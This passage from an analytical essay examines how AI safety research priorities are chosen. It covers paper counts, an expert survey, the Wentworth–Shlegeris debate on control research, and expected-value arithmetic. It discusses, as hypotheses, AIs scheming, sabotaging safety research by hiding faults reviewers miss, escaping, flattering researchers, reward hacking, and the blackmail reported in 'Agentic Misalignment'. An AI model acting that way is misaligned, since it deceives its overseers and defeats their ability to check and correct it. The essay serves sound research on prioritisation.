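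The total amount of safety research depends on how safety is defined. Silva counts 1,282 safety papers in 2025, or 6.4% of the papers accepted that year. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords at a similar set of conferences and found over 2,000, or about 12%. Their count includes work on discrimination and hate speech, most of which Silva classes as ethics. A topic's share of safety research can therefore halve or double with the definition, just as a failure mode's share of failures depends on what counts as a failure.

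A topic's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers on it grows. Ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025, but that was 836 papers, more than the 318 that all ten conferences together accepted in 2020.

### Why some problems get little attention

Chalkidis and Søgaard worry that people who rely too much on AI may lose skills or become addicted. They found that 10 of about 18,000 papers published in 2025 were about threats to thinking and mental health. Company documents on models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also contained little about these threats.

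Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five reasons. Companies concentrate on harms that the law covers and on those that would put off customers. A violent image is easier to identify than a gradual loss of skill, and researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. Academics tend to follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. The two researchers acknowledge that this list relies heavily on their own perception.

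Other researchers blame the field's incentives or its values. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion, misinformation or hallucination. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales, and that outsiders lack the data to do that research themselves. Silva argues that the field's idea of catastrophe excludes harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva recognizes that this is partly because most work on bias is classed as ethics, but only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in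 terms of safety.

None of these explanations involves confusing rates with shares. If most of them are right, correcting the statistics would change research agendas only a little, because a researcher who picks a topic for its funding or its ease of publication may never have compared failure rates.

A small share of papers also doesn't show that a topic is neglected. The value of another paper depends on how much harm it would prevent. The thousandth paper on a common failure may prevent less harm than the tenth on a rare one, or more if the rare one is intractable. Showing that researchers have divided their effort badly requires an estimate of how much harm more work on each topic would prevent.

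### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked for such estimates. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They used the same scale to rate how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress in the area. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

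| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
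| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Rating research areas by importance and tractability comes closer to measuring the marginal value of research than ranking risks does. The risk ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected, for example, don't show where more research would help. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, including supply-chain security and some work on understanding models' reasoning. A funder with $1 billion might reasonably start with those areas.

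But the ranking is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the tractability of weapons tests had rated it one point lower, that area's score would have fallen to 18.67, and it would have dropped from second place to below the other four in the table. The score also multiplies ordinal ratings, a practice the car industry has moved away from for ranking failures. Many of the people invited had written the main papers in these areas, so they may have been rating their own work. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

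Tests for deception and scheming come third in this ranking, but only 14 of Silva's safety papers have either as their main topic. This is weak evidence that the subject deserves more work than it gets, because there were only four raters and the count misses work outside conferences. The comparison also doesn't show why researchers chose other topics.

### Wentworth and Shlegeris on scheming

Arguments about failure-mode shares can play a part in decisions about research, as a public dispute over control research shows. Control research aims to prevent catastrophes even if AIs are scheming. In a January 2025 post, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that it has little effect on existential risk because scheming by early powerful AI accounts for only a small part of that risk.

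In Wentworth's argument, developers first build an AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. They later build a superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human and, in his view, will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems. Many people hope the early AI will solve those problems, but Wentworth thinks it will more likely produce "slop", meaning research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The developers can't safely build a superintelligence to check the research, so they believe it, build the superintelligence, and discover the mistake too late.

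This scenario doesn't require deliberate deception. The early AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favorite ideas. Managers might adopt a simplified version of a good solution, or never ask for one. Someone might test the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, although its research is wrong. Wentworth describes several such variants and believes that together they are much more likely than a catastrophe caused by early scheming.

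He also reports that many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for early scheming but says that most of the danger lies elsewhere. If his report is accurate, these researchers have mistaken the rate of one failure mode for the total failure rate, and would therefore think that preventing scheming removes nearly all the danger. This is the nearest thing in the dispute to a documented confusion that could misdirect research, but it is one critic's account of his opponents' reasoning, and he doesn't name any of them.

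Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, replied that Wentworth had described the limitations of control reasonably but hadn't shown that it should receive less than, "say, 20%" of the effort on AI safety. He considers it robustly useful to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research, and thinks the burden of proof is on those who would ignore the problem. He didn't estimate how large the benefit is, because it depends on complicated forecasts. For example, an AI that escaped might push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

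Shlegeris added that slop is probably a much harder problem if the AI is also scheming. An AI that wants its successors to be dangerous could hide mistakes in its safety research, and Wentworth's two explanations for bad research would then overlap. Wentworth answered that the AIs are unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for this to be the main difficulty. Eight months later he wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had never debated it. The disagreement, he wrote, was over whether early scheming is likely and hard to fix compared with other problems.

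Other readers suggested that control research could backfire by preventing small disasters that would have frightened people into caution, which might make a later, larger disaster more likely. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to alignment research too, and that control techniques might catch an AI misbehaving, which could also alert people to the danger.

### A commenter's numbers

One commenter assigned invented probabilities to Wentworth's two stages, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in the first and a 99% risk in the second if humanity survives the first. Humanity's chance of surviving both would then be 0.9% (90% × 1%).

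If $1 billion spent on control research halves the first risk from 10% to 5%, the chance of survival rises from 0.9% to 0.95% (95% × 1%). If the same sum spent on alignment research instead cuts the second risk from 99% to 98%, the chance of survival rises from 0.9% to 1.8% (90% × 2%), a gain 18 times as large.

In an example with 2,000 possible futures, 200 end in the first phase, 1,782 end in the second and 18 survive. Halving the first risk lets 100 more futures reach the second phase, but 99 of them end there, so only one more survives. Cutting the second risk from 99% to 98% instead saves 18 more of the 1,800 futures that reach the second phase.

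The first phase causes about 10% of the catastrophes and the second about 90%. Dividing the money in proportion to these shares would favor the second phase by about 9 to 1, half the ratio implied by the commenter's figures. The rough agreement is a coincidence, because the shares don't measure what $1 billion buys or how many of the rescued futures go on to survive.

The commenter justified the two reductions by assuming that each $1 billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving a phase (the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe). The table keeps the first phase's risk at 10% and varies the second's from 99%. It compares halving the first risk with work on the second phase that either cuts its risk by one percentage point or doubles the odds of surviving it.

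| Second-phase risk | First phase's share of catastrophes | Gain from halving the first risk | Gain from cutting the second risk by one point | Gain from doubling the odds in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 0.05 points | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 90% | 11% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 7.4 points |
| 50% | 18% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points | 15 points |
| 10% | 53% | 4.5 points | 0.9 points | 4.3 points |

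When the second risk falls from 99% to 90%, the first phase's share of catastrophes barely changes, but halving the first risk becomes ten times as valuable because ten times as many of the futures it saves also survive the second. If $1 billion cuts the second risk by one percentage point whatever its level, control research is the better choice whenever that risk is below 82%. If the money instead doubles the odds of avoiding the second risk, alignment research is better until that risk falls to about 10%. The choice depends on how pessimistic one is about superintelligence, and at least as much on how research spending reduces risk, for which neither side offered evidence.

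The commenter's model also treats the phases as separate, which Shlegeris disputes. If control research also lowered the second risk from 99% to 98.9% by preventing sabotage, its gain would almost triple, from 0.05 to about 0.15 points. If it lowered the second risk to about 98.1%, its gain would match that of alignment research.

The commenter concluded that people should spend billions on both kinds of research. This is consistent with the ratio of 1 to 18, because the worse of two options can still be excellent value for money. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.05 percentage points for $1 billion would save 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each. Someone who accepts the numbers should put the first billion into alignment research, but has no reason to stop there unless the money runs out or the returns fall.

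Wentworth's case is therefore strongest for someone with a fixed budget who shares his pessimism about superintelligence and thinks that control does little for the second phase. Shlegeris's figure of 20% would need an argument about diminishing returns, since neither the shares nor the ratio of benefits implies it. The two disagree about how probable scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but neither confuses a share with a rate.

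### Dismissing a failure because it is rare today

Wentworth's side of the dispute includes a version of the common inference that a failure mode rare among present failures will matter little later. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that if slop and scheming both continued at roughly the levels seen in today's AIs, slop would be "the far bigger barrier" to using AI to align stronger systems.

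The conditional sentence is probably true, but its condition is the weak point. Suppose 99% of the faults in AI-written research are slop and 1% are sabotage. If developers eliminate 99% of the slop and none of the sabotage, each will account for about half of the remaining faults. Today's shares don't indicate which kind developers will reduce faster. Successful sabotage is also harder to detect than ordinary mistakes, so its measured share may already be too low.

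Wentworth's own best guess is that strong AI will require a change in technology as large as the one that led to today's language models. He says that extrapolating from current systems makes much less sense in that case.

Strauss and colleagues come close to the same inference when they call lawsuits over AI a useful guide to which safety research to prioritize. They point to cases about chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright suits. They don't claim that rare harms are unimportant, but a research agenda based on lawsuits would give no weight to a harm that has no victims yet, and little to one whose victims don't know that AI was involved.

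The best argument for using present failures to set research priorities is that they are real, and a forecast based on observed behavior is easier to correct than one based on an imagined scenario. The lawsuits also involve identifiable people whom research could help now. Present failures are a sound basis for choosing work on current products over the next year or so, but they become a weaker guide the more the systems, or how people use them, are likely to change.

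### Inferring the causes of catastrophes from minor errors

A related mistake is to assume that catastrophes will have the same mix of causes as ordinary errors. Hägele and colleagues come close to this when they base advice about reward hacking on errors in exams and programming tasks. Wentworth similarly reasons from the slop in today's answers to the end of humanity.

As with the slips and systematic errors discussed earlier, the share of each kind of error doesn't show how likely it is to become catastrophic. Suppose 98% of the faults in AI-written safety research are slop and 2% are sabotage. Reviewers miss one in 1,000 of the slop faults but one in 20 of the sabotage faults, because a saboteur chooses faults that reviewers are likely to miss. Out of 100,000 faults, 98 from slop and 100 from sabotage get through. A researcher who looked only at the faults reviewers caught would think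 that sabotage hardly mattered, even though it accounts for about half of the faults they missed.

Wentworth has a better argument than simple extrapolation, though. He observes that AIs do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check, and produce more slop as checking gets harder. Training rewards answers that evaluators like, and evaluators have predictable biases, so a model can learn to satisfy those biases instead of finding the truth. Aligning a superintelligence is among the hardest kinds of work to check, so if he is right, slop becomes more dangerous where the stakes are highest. His argument therefore addresses how dangerous slop is as well as how common it is.

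A commenter objected that an AI as skilled as a good alignment researcher would know when it was producing slop. Wentworth replied that a model could have the ability to do good research and still write what a less competent person would write, because its training doesn't reward it for doing better. This is a reason slop could persist in capable models, but it doesn't establish how often reviewers would miss slop compared with sabotage. Researchers could start to measure this by planting both kinds of fault in technical work and recording which ones experts miss.

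### Two errors without a documented case

The other two confusions are easy to describe, but the examples here are hypothetical.

In the first example, serious incidents at an AI company fall from 500 to 50 a year, and those involving deception fall from 10 to 5. A foundation triples its grants for work on deception because deception's share of serious incidents has risen from 2% to 10%.

The grants could still be a good idea. Deception's share of incidents rose because deceptive incidents fell by half while all the others fell by more than 90%. The rise is a poor reason for alarm, but it suggests that the company's current methods work less well against deception. A foundation that wants to reduce the remaining incidents has good reason to ask why and to look for new methods.

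In the second example, a government agency has $10 million to spend on the two failures from the earlier comparison of test rates. One occurs in 90% of test runs but makes up less than 1% of the cases in practice, and the other occurs in 0.1% of runs of a different test. The first failure would get almost all of the money if the agency divided it in proportion to the test rates, but about $90,000 if the agency divided it in proportion to cases.

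Funders could make this error because the research literature rarely shows how often a tested situation arises. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and only 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. These figures are not evidence that any funder has made the error.

A high failure rate in tests can also be a legitimate reason to fund research. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs is much easier to study than one that occurs in 0.1%, since a researcher can change one detail and see the effect within a few dozen runs. If both failures have the same cause, it may be easier to find by studying the 90% failure, even if the situation that produces it is rarer. The agency would also be right to favor the 90% failure if it depended on access that companies were about to give their agents, as the blackmail in *Agentic Misalignment* did. The situation could then become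 common before anyone had found a remedy.
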